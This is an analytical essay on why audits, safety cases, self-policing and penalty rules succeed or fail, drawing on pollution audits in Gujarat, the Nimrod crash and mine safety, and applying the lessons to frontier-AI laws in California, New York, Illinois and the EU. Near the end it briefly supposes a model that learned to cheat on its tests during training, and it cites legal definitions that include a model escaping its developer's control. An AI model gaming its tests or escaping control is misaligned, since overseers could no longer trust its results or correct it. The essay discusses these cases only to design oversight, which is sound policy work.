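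The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, but some remained. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of the treated plants just under the particle limit, while the colleges found only 14 per cent there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

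About six months after the last audits, pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers, which gave only the worst polluters much to fear from accurate reports. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent where it was more than ten times the limit.

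The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers have reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

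Every treated plant got all the reforms together, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The reforms also depend on one another. If the law only raised auditors' pay, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. If it only added back-checks, plants would still choose their auditors, and auditors known for leniency would still get work. If it only assigned auditors at random, the fee might still not cover the cost of taking the samples. A legislature that adopts only the cheapest part therefore can't expect a proportional share of the benefit.

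There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the treated plants was falling until the accuracy bonus began, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. Under the ordinary system, auditors became more accurate after a college had back-checked one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

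### Harms that no instrument reads

The colleges could repeat an auditor's work because they had instruments that measure smoke and waste water. Checking a reviewer's conclusion that a refinery's hazard analysis is thorough requires a second reviewer, and two honest experts may disagree. Paying reviewers to match the second reviewer would encourage them to give the conventional opinion. A reviewer who spotted a danger most colleagues would miss would lose money by reporting it.

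Oversight of AI training can fail because raters click through without reading or because an error is too subtle for them to notice. Having independent raters repeat a random sample of the judgements used to train a model would expose the careless raters, but not the errors that both raters miss. A bonus for agreement would reward both raters for approving those errors.

Random assignment and central payment don't require a measuring instrument. They remove the reviewer's reason to please the firm, although they don't guarantee that the reviewer is right. Even in a field that depends on judgement, many claims are matters of fact, such as whether staff tested an alarm or how many listed hazards are unresolved, and a back-check can cover those.

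### What makes an auditor report more?

Many large brands hire auditors to check their suppliers against a code of conduct. Some violations, such as a blocked fire exit, are easy to see, but child labour is very hard to detect because a manager can send the children home for the day. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

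Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories don't affect the results. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
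|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4 per cent fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8 per cent fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more per audit |
| The team included men and women, not only men | 7 per cent more |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no detectable difference, so the training that mattered was in skills such as spotting a falsified payroll. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors look where they looked last time and may grow close to the managers. In interviews, auditors said most factory workers are women and speak more openly to other women, which may help explain why all-male teams found fewer violations.

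These are counts of what auditors reported, and nobody back-checked them, so a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. The company assigned auditors mostly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that tougher auditors went to worse factories, but neither the assignments nor who paid was randomised. Still, the results for payment and familiarity are in the same direction as those from Gujarat. The effect of payment is modest, perhaps because the auditing company also has to satisfy the brand, even when the supplier pays.

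Making auditors more independent wouldn't help them find harms they aren't looking for. ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’* describes an analysis of 235,000 violations that supply-chain auditors found over three years. Only 935 were specific to gender, and the most common were ones that auditors can easily detect. BSR, a business network that works on sustainability, points to a factory programme in Jordan that relied on local labour law, which didn't mention sexual harassment at work.

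### Nimrod: a case for a conclusion already reached

Some industries ask firms to pass an inspection and also to write a safety case, a documented argument that a system will be acceptably safe in a particular setting. Its writers divide this claim into smaller ones, such as "fuel cannot reach a hot surface", and give evidence for each. Kelly (2011), who helped develop the method at the University of York, argues that developers know more about their products than regulators do, and that regulators struggle to judge scattered evidence when the reasoning behind it is unstated. A safety case should give regulators that reasoning in a form they can challenge.

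British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had been in service since 1969. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of its safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

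On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a hot pipe low in the fuselage. The pipe had been a danger since about 1969, and later modifications had increased that danger.

The executive summary of Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people working on it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and the fatal fire hazard was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team failed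 to read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) writes that he thinks this should have been taken as a warning. He also says that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base, who knew it best, had no part in the safety case, and that very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

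Anyone could have seen before the aircraft burned that two in five hazards were still open, even though the hazard that mattered is easier to pick out in hindsight. The conflict of interest seen in Gujarat doesn't explain the failure, because QinetiQ was advising the ministry, not BAE. But the ministry also wanted the work finished and believed the aircraft was safe. Having someone other than the firm pay the checker helps only if that payer wants to hear bad news.

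Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended keeping them but making them shorter, renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety, and writing them in-house with help from crews and mechanics. At an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a railway inspector similarly testified that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

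This is consistent with Gujarat, where the outsiders who improved the audits were checking work, not writing it. A safety case needs writers who know the aircraft and checkers who won't be penalized for finding it unsafe. Haddon-Cave's plan doesn't completely separate these roles, since it would have the regulator own each risk case. The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority, according to Haddon-Cave's 2009 statement on the review.

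### Leveson's critique and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem with safety cases lies in the method as well as in how people use it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) writes that approval systems differ widely in how they determine whether a product is safe enough and what evidence they require. Safety cases require evidence that the product is safe, and Leveson's main objection is that this invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports existing beliefs. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely resemble Haddon-Cave's.

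An engineer who has to show that fuel can't reach a hot pipe may be satisfied with a drawing that shows a seal between them. An engineer who has to find a way for fuel to reach the pipe will ask how old the seal is, what happens if a tank overflows, and whether anyone has ever found fuel there. The first engineer can stop looking much sooner, even if both are equally able and honest.

Leveson has also suggested that the bias spreads to the regulator, who reads the firm's argument and starts to think the way the firm does. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a related problem, a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

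Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject criticisms that rest on false premises, such as the idea that firms write the safety case only after development ends. They also point out that critics could ask the same questions of any safety activity. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

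Others doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf didn't "suffer from it in spades". That was a fair question in 2014, but the 737 MAX has since cast doubt on its assumption that they didn't. A post on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in civil aerospace and in safety-case proceedings, and that assessors treat them alike. Its author does see bias in some of the standards, such as an international one that lets firms reuse old software as "proven in use" on evidence the author considers weak.

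Both sides accept that people who set out to prove a system safe may overlook dangers, but they disagree about whether a different kind of document would help. The Nimrod case can't settle this, because people who think an aircraft is "safe anyway" could do any analysis carelessly. Most of the argument rests on accidents and professional experience. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give similar teams the same flawed design, ask some to show that it is safe and others to find how it could fail, and count the flaws each team reports.

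British regulators have written the criticisms into their own guidance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3* has a chapter on common pitfalls. Such lists help reviewers who are looking for problems, but other reviewers can treat them as one more checklist to tick off.

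### What makes a review adversarial?

A reviewer meant to find flaws needs instructions to look for ways the system could fail. Haddon-Cave cites Kelly's warning that a safety case needs one person with the skill to write it and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the challenger is too often missing. Reviewers paid for each fault will find plenty of small ones, and Haddon-Cave complains that safety cases already give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The Gujarat bonus avoided this problem by rewarding readings that matched the back-check rather than high readings.

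Reviewers also need the raw evidence, which the colleges in Gujarat got by taking their own samples. A finished safety case contains only the claims its writers chose to include. A reviewer with access to the Nimrod's hazard log could have counted the open entries in an afternoon. Reviewers should also be able to visit without notice. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, but the colleges came unannounced. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, a former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

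If a reviewer can report only to the firm, the firm can ignore the findings. The right to publish prevents this and lets other experts check the reviewer. Haddon-Cave's terms of reference provided for an immediate interim report if the inquiry found anything that affected the safety of Nimrods still flying. Firms have legitimate secrets, so a reviewer can leave out a design detail or delay a finding that would help a saboteur. But if the firm decides what to leave out, it can still suppress findings.

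Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny changes how firms behave. *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes* (Toffel, Short and Ouellet, 2013) studied 31,915 audits in 43 countries and found that factories followed labour codes more closely in countries with a freer press. The link was stronger where many international campaign groups were active. Countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, so the press may not explain the whole difference. Any effect it has presumably depends on someone being able to tell journalists what happens inside a factory.

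The person who knows about a problem is often an employee. An outside reviewer has to guess which records to ask for, while an engineer on the project may already know which test went badly. But employees who speak up can lose their jobs, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. Whistleblower protection reduces that risk by forbidding the firm to punish them, and a confidential channel makes it harder for the firm to identify them. Haddon-Cave recommended a "reporting culture" and a "just culture" for military aviation. These terms usually mean that people report problems readily because they trust that an honest mistake won't be treated like recklessness.

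Nimrod also shows a limit to this protection. The mechanics knew about fuel leaks, but most hadn't heard of the safety case, so they couldn't have reported that it was wrong. The people at BAE who knew how many hazards were open could have reported it, but they had written the document, and three BAE managers were among those the inquiry blamed. Protection is more useful if the firm also has to show its safety claims to the staff who do the work. Even then, if a whole team has come to regard leaks as normal, nobody will think to report them.

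### Do tougher reviewers make firms secretive?

A firm that expects a hostile reviewer may write less down, route awkward findings through its lawyers and answer only the questions it is asked. A hostile reviewer could therefore learn less than a friendly one. Lawyers' advice on diversity training after the Lucky Stores case gives this concern some support.

In Gujarat, stricter auditing did not lead more plants to withhold their reports. In the first year, 70 per cent of plants under the stricter system filed an audit, compared with 74 per cent of plants under the ordinary one. In the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. But about three plants in ten filed nothing under either system, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the ordinary system these included some of the dirtiest. A company can also keep a worrying discussion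 off the record more easily than a plant can hide smoke from a college with its own instruments.

Friendly reviewers don't reliably get candour either. Haddon-Cave describes QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant", and BAE still concealed the open hazards. Factory managers may well tell a familiar auditor more, but if they do, it doesn't show in the number of violations reported.

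Regulators can reduce the problem by keeping near-miss reports confidential, as in the American offshore system, while a separate reviewer with the power to demand evidence examines the firm's claims. The law can also require firms to keep certain records, such as every hazard raised and who closed it, so that a missing record is itself a violation. People can still hold back in meetings, and how much they do will depend partly on the penalty the firm faces for a problem it discovers itself.

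## What consequences make firms act on their own plans?

A firm that checks its own work may discover that it has been breaking the law. To make firms less afraid of finding out, the EPA can reduce or waive some penalties under its Audit Policy if a firm reports its own violation and commits to monitoring itself systematically from then on. The EPA can't easily see whether the firm keeps that commitment, so the policy is useful for studying when firms do what they have promised.

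Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed hundreds of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They counted a facility as following through if its compliance improved after it disclosed a violation and agreed to police itself. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had agreed to police themselves without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were much less likely to follow through.

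An earlier paper on the same policy, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), instead counted abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer of these events afterwards, but only if they already had clean records. Regulators also began to inspect the facilities with clean records less often, which the paper calls an "inspection holiday", and kept watching the others about as closely as before.

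Toffel and Short take this as a sign that regulators were sorting good facilities from bad ones. But fewer inspections are an awkward reward if close inspection is part of what makes firms keep their word. Toffel and Short discuss an economic model in which a promise of fewer inspections persuades firms to invest in checking themselves. The model assumes that the regulator can see this investment perfectly, but in practice the regulator has to visit to see it.

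### Why did threats do worse than inspections?

The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that firms which began to police themselves only after the EPA threatened to punish them did not improve their compliance. Short explained to the magazine that self-policing depends on people who want to do the right thing, and that a threat turns it into a game of cat and mouse.

A firm that considers only costs might behave the same way. In Coglianese and Lazer's penalty model, firms shelve their plans when the threat only makes them sign up, even if nobody's motives change.

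The threat may also change who signs up. Suppose 20 facilities out of 100 are serious about policing themselves. Without a threat, 15 of those 20 sign up, along with 5 of the other 80, so three-quarters of the participants are serious. With a threat, all 100 sign up, and only a fifth are serious. The average participant does much worse, although the threat hasn't made any facility less serious. Toffel and Short make a related argument from signalling theory, which holds that a gesture identifies good firms only if it is too burdensome for bad ones to fake. Many voluntary programmes fail this test. The EPA promoted one on waste by telling firms that "the amount of time and money you invest is up to you!" Admitting to a violation demands more of a firm, but it reveals less about the firm if it would be punished for staying silent.

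The study can't settle which explanation is right, because nobody assigned threats or inspections at random. Regulators probably threatened firms they already suspected. Researchers can allow for a plant's official record, but not for what an inspector knew and never wrote down. Recorded violations are also an unreliable measure of compliance when inspections vary, since a plant on an inspection holiday will have fewer of them even if it hasn't changed. The count of toxic releases is less affected by this problem, because a release happens whether or not an inspector is there, though somebody still has to record it.

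In the randomised experiment in Gujarat, extra visits barely improved compliance, which is a reason for caution about inspections too. But most of those visits probably went to plants that had little to fear from them, and the plants hadn't made any commitments that an inspector could hold them to. Inspections probably help most when the inspector can check a specific commitment and act if the plant has broken it.

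### Deterrence, and why it usually falls short

In the standard economic account, the ideal expected penalty equals the harm that a violation does to society (Langevoort 2016, *Cultures of Compliance*). Self-interest would lead a firm facing that penalty to spend the right amount on preventing violations, and the law wouldn't need to address its procedures.

Actual penalties seem to be well below the ideal. Langevoort cites an estimate by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that the average penalty for bribing foreign officials was nine times too low, given how rarely firms were caught and how much they expected to gain. Enforcement also tends to weaken during economic booms. In addition, managers make the firm's decisions, and a manager may collect a bonus this year for something that costs the shareholders a fine in five years, after the manager has left.

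Legislators and prosecutors therefore require compliance programmes as a second-best solution when they can't raise the expected penalty for an offence far enough. But whatever keeps that penalty too low, such as a small chance of detection, will often keep the expected penalty for neglecting the programme too low as well. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

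### From persuasion to prosecution

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start by assuming good faith and offering advice, then become gradually more punitive if a firm doesn't cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid, with frequent persuasion at the base and rare, severe punishments at the tip. The punishments have to be credible, or firms will have no reason to listen to the advice.

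Coal mining in New South Wales shows what happens when safety laws are weakly enforced. In 1996, four miners at the Gretley colliery drowned when they broke through into old, flooded workings. In the previous seven years, 33 people had died in the state's coal mines without any prosecutions. Years earlier, the same inspectorate had routinely warned managers at an asbestos mine in Baryulgil before inspections, which let them clean up and disguise the worst breaches.

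After Gretley, the government set up an investigations unit staffed mostly by former police officers, and by August 2008 the inspectorate had won 33 prosecutions under a new enforcement policy. For *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) interviewed managers, miners, union officials and inspectors about the change. Managers thought it unfair that a court could convict someone who was neither reckless nor malicious. In the Gretley case, the company had relied on plans of the old workings supplied by a government department, and the court held that it should have checked them.

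Companies and inspectors became less willing to share information. One inspector said that managers refused to talk without a lawyer present 10 to 20 per cent of the time. A mining company complained that lessons from fatal accidents took more than two years to reach other mines, because nobody would discuss the causes during a prosecution. Many inspectors stopped giving safety advice in case a company later used it as a defence. Some managers turned down jobs that carried legal responsibility for safety.

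Most of the inspectors agreed with managers that prosecution makes mines less safe, though managers who fear prosecution have an interest in saying so. Gunningham and Sinclair found no credible statistics either way, since deaths were too few to show a trend and injury figures were unreliable. Trade unionists and some academics thought the industry was overreacting. The earlier openness may also have achieved little, since mines told inspectors a great deal before 1996 and the inspectors did very little about it.

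A minority of inspectors had kept the trust of the mines they visited. One described the job as "80 per cent advisor and 20 per cent policeman". These inspectors gave advice first, issued a formal directive if the mine couldn't or wouldn't see the problem, and left prosecution for mines that still refused. This approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, although the inspectors had arrived at it by experience. The police-style unit was sometimes useful too. One inspector called it in after patiently raising a series of similar incidents with a company that wouldn't deal with them.

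An inspector can work this way only by visiting often enough to know which firms are cooperating. Inspectors visited sizeable mines in New South Wales about every six weeks. A regulator that inspects a firm once a year, as the FDA did with fish processors, has little basis for deciding when to escalate.

### The people who fill in the forms

Penalties and inspections act on the company, but workers and junior managers carry out the plan. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) uses 151 interviews at 13 Australian mines to examine how head office's plans were carried out on site. Government rules in two of the country's three mining jurisdictions required safety management systems, and the larger companies had their own.

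A multinational that the researchers call Minerals Inc had put real effort into its safety system, with detailed standards, regular audits, an electronic database and a programme in which people observed one another's work. Head office thought safety was good for business and believed the company went well beyond what the law required. Yet among five of its mines that shared the same standards, the worst performed about half as well as the best on a score that combined injury rates with audit results.

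Workers at all three low-ranking mines deeply mistrusted the managers. They kept quiet about incidents for fear they might "get nailed for something", and thought safety procedures existed to protect management. Some of this mistrust went back decades, to strikes, lockouts and fatal disasters, and miners passed the stories on to new recruits. The supervisors who led each crew underground had usually come from its ranks and were reluctant to enforce rules against their friends. Several described humiliating reprimands from their bosses for putting safety before production.

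At another mine, workers had to fill in a safety card at the start of each shift and before each new job, to make them think through what could go wrong. Workers commonly took a week's worth of cards home and completed them in advance. They said managers would be angry with them for wasting time if they stopped to fill in a card properly, so the consequences at this mine fell on the people who followed the procedure.

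Interviews at 13 mines can't prove that mistrust caused the poor results. Accidents also create mistrust, which probably explains some of the link between the two. But workers who don't trust managers report fewer injuries, which would make the worst mines look safer than they were.

Gunningham and Sinclair argue that closer surveillance by head office can make matters worse, because people take it as a sign of distrust and respond by complying only superficially. Short and Toffel found that surveillance helped, but they studied EPA inspections of companies, and a company decides how much time and money safety gets. The miners and supervisors checked by an internal audit may have no control over either. An outside inspector who finds perfect safety cards should therefore ask whether the shift schedule allows any time to fill them in.

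The better mines had made changes that workers could see. At one of them, the manager followed up complaints and had shut the whole mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Workers generally accepted being told that nothing would be done about a complaint, as long as somebody had looked into it. The observation programme, which miners elsewhere resented as a way to blame them, succeeded at a mine where managers had involved a respected group of miners early on. Although a law can hold the company responsible for the conditions under which people do the required work, and can let an inspector talk to the crew alone, it can't order workers to trust their managers.

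### What American prosecutors ask

Prosecutors face a similar problem when a company accused of a crime points to its compliance programme. Under the Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The September 2024 version was still in use in spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. PubKGroup's *DOJ Fraud Section Publishes Criteria Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs* describes the guidance as a set of common questions, on subjects such as culture, risk assessment, training and internal investigations, which prosecutors adapt to the case.

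This is better than ticking off a code of conduct and a training course, which is how Krawiec said judges assessed such programmes. Prosecutors also look at what the company did once it knew about the offence. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* lists what the department expects, including an analysis of the root cause, action to address it and discipline for the employees responsible. A department official said in March 2026 that companies should start making improvements as soon as they understand the cause, and not wait for settlement talks. Improvements made before those talks are more convincing evidence that the company is serious.

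It is much less clear that any of this changes how companies behave. Langevoort thinks that compliance practices spread between companies more through pressure to conform than through evidence that they work, and quotes a compliance officer who said of their own programme, "We just don't know if it works." Outsiders find it even harder to judge whether a programme works, because successful companies are usually good at making an impression, and their managers may believe it themselves. In 2001 *Harvard Business Review* published an admiring article about how the chipmaker Intel avoided antitrust problems, but Intel had serious ones not long afterwards.

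Settlements with American regulators often require the company to audit its own compliance, but Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that her research shows this doesn't help. James Salzman, a law professor who had managed environmental affairs for a manufacturer, added that self-audits need support from senior managers, who give it more readily when the idea is their own. Companies that settle also tend to have worse records to begin with, which made it harder for the imposed audits to work.

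In March 2026 the Justice Department extended its leniency for companies that confess. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that a company which reports its own misconduct may avoid charges or pay a much smaller penalty. If it also cooperates fully, the department won't require an independent monitor, an outsider who checks for some years that the company is keeping its promises. Reducing punishment in return for a confession is sensible. Giving up the monitor is harder to justify if firms keep their commitments mainly when somebody is watching. A company that expects an expensive monitor may prefer to keep quiet, but a few unannounced checks would cost far less.

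### Penalties for looking

A firm that will be punished for what it finds out about itself has a reason not to look, and leniency is meant to solve this. Langevoort notes that American law is especially prone to the problem, because a company is criminally liable for almost anything an employee does on the job, however hard the company tried to prevent it.

A hypothetical case shows how much leniency is needed. A firm has a violation that carries a fine of 100 and would cost 20 to fix. An internal check, which costs almost nothing, would reveal it. An inspector has a 10 per cent chance of finding it and would then make the firm pay both amounts. The table gives the firm's expected cost under different rules. Each of the last two rules adds something to the one above it.

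| Rule | Doesn't look | Finds it and hides it | Finds it and reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fine for everyone | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Half the fine for firms that report | 12 | 12 | 70 |
| No fine for firms that report | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Also an extra fine of 500 for hiding it | 12 | 62 | 20 |
| Also an expected penalty of 50 for skipping the check | 62 | 62 | 20 |

Halving the fine for firms that report their own problems achieves nothing here, and even waiving it isn't enough, because a firm that reports still has to pay for the repair. A heavy fine for concealment deters a firm from hiding a problem it knows about, but the firm can avoid that fine by not checking. It comes forward only when skipping the check is expensive too.

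The same is true of Coglianese and Lazer's example, in which a 10 per cent chance of being forced to spend $2 million turns an expected gain of $100,000 into a loss. The $2 million is the cost of a safety measure, so an amnesty wouldn't remove it. Promises of leniency address the fear of punishment, but a firm that mainly fears the cost of fixing problems will have to be forced to look for them.

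More inspection also helps. If the inspector's chance of finding the violation rises from 10 to 25 per cent, not looking costs the firm 30, and it will report under the third rule without any further penalties. Surveillance and leniency therefore work well together, which may be another reason Short and Toffel found better results where regulators monitored closely.

### How aviation protects reports

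In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a scheme for reporting such incidents, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who sends in a report within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA finds out about the violation another way, though the FAA may still put the violation on record. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots who have had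 another violation in the past five years.

Gunningham and Sinclair cite John Braithwaite's comparison of American criminal justice, which focuses on punishment and performs badly, with airline safety, which focuses on correcting mistakes and performs extremely well. Reporting rules don't fully explain the difference. Pilots can die in the same crashes as their passengers, so they have an unusually strong reason to want hazards fixed. Airlines also lose customers after a crash, while a food processor may never be linked to the people it made ill.

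Aviation's rules also protect the individual more than the company. A pilot who reports a confusing chart doesn't have to pay for a new one, but an engineer who reports a product fault may cost the employer millions. A regulator's promise not to punish the engineer is of limited use if the employer still can. In the New South Wales mines, unlike in aviation, the people best placed to explain an accident were the ones most likely to face charges for it.

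### What to punish and what to protect

Gunningham has proposed three tests for when to prosecute a mining company, and they suit process mandates well. The first is how much danger the company created, whether or not anyone was hurt. A regulator that prosecutes only after a death will miss companies that took the same risk but were luckier. The second is the company's record, including how it responded to earlier warnings. The third is fault, meaning intent, recklessness or a serious failure to do what could reasonably be expected. Gunningham and Sinclair argue that a few well-chosen prosecutions a year are enough, because firms respond to the risk they believe they face.

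On these tests, concealment deserves the heaviest penalty because it is deliberate, leaves the danger in place, and stops other firms from learning about it. Falsifying a record deserves the same penalty, at least when a manager arranged it or made honest records impossible. The miner with a week's worth of cards is a poor target for that penalty. A firm's failure to follow its own plan deserves the next heaviest, especially when the firm skips a check or carries on after a result that should have made it stop. Such failures are fairly easy to prove because the firm has already written down what it should have done.

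Punishing firms for breaking their own plans gives them a reason to promise less, as the earlier example of the omitted hazard showed. The law therefore has to set a minimum for what a plan covers. Firms also need room to change their plans, because a firm that discovers a better method shouldn't have to choose between using it and following an outdated plan. It could be free to depart from the plan if it records the reason beforehand and tells the regulator, which would make an unexplained departure much harder to excuse.

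An honest report of a problem should be safe for the person who makes it and, in most cases, for the firm. Suppose an AI developer's monitoring shows during training that a model has learned to cheat on its tests. If the finding itself leads to a fine, the developer can avoid fines by monitoring less. The law should instead penalise a developer that deletes the finding, or that continues the training run when its own plan required a pause.

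This protection should cover a firm's report but not the problem it describes. A firm that reports the same fault every year and never repairs it has been candid, but its reports are also good evidence that it knew about the fault. It is harder to decide whether to protect a firm that promptly confesses to something reckless. In aviation, deliberate violations get no protection, while the Justice Department may spare a company that confesses even to a crime. The department's approach will bring in more confessions, and it makes most sense where investigators would otherwise be unlikely to discover the offence.

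## How far do current AI laws meet the four conditions?

Cary Coglianese, who with Lazer identified when laws that require firms to plan suit an industry, has since applied the idea to AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), he and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. For example, a ban on using race as an input won't stop a model from discriminating if it picks up the same pattern from postcodes, and the ban could keep the developer from detecting the discrimination. They want the law instead to require firms to plan, test, monitor and correct their systems, and to keep doing so for as long as the systems are in use.

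Coglianese and Crum's proposal covers training. One of their examples is a model that is meant to look for abnormalities in chest X-rays but learns to sort the images by the timestamps in the corners. Developers can discourage this by adding information from radiologists during training, such as where they look on a scan. The proposal wouldn't require this method, which is expensive and doesn't always work, but a firm would have to consider it and explain its decision.

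The argument from variety is weaker for the laws discussed here than for AI in general. AI is used in film recommendations, car brakes and chatbots, which have little in common, but these laws cover a handful of companies that make broadly similar models. The other argument, from the speed of change, still applies.

Coglianese and Crum also warn that without continuing oversight by a regulator, firms may "go through the motions" of planning. They conclude that the law must require some kind of auditing and specify what auditors may learn about a model's training. Their evidence that planning laws can work includes the state laws on toxic chemicals and a fall in illness after the FDA's HACCP rule for juice. But the benefit of the chemical laws had disappeared within about six years, so the warning deserves at least as much attention as the recommendation.

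### Three American laws with much the same text

California acted first. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. The result, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026.

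New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that its duties were broad and not specific enough. Legislators rewrote it to follow California's law, and the governor signed the changes in March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under that act, large developers must register with the state from January 2027, and the main duties start a year later.

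All three laws apply to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

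A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

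These are fairly pure process mandates. No law sets a threshold for unacceptable danger or specifies which safeguard a developer must use. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording is probably an improvement, but neither word gives a regulator a standard for identifying a poor answer.

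### The European rules

The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

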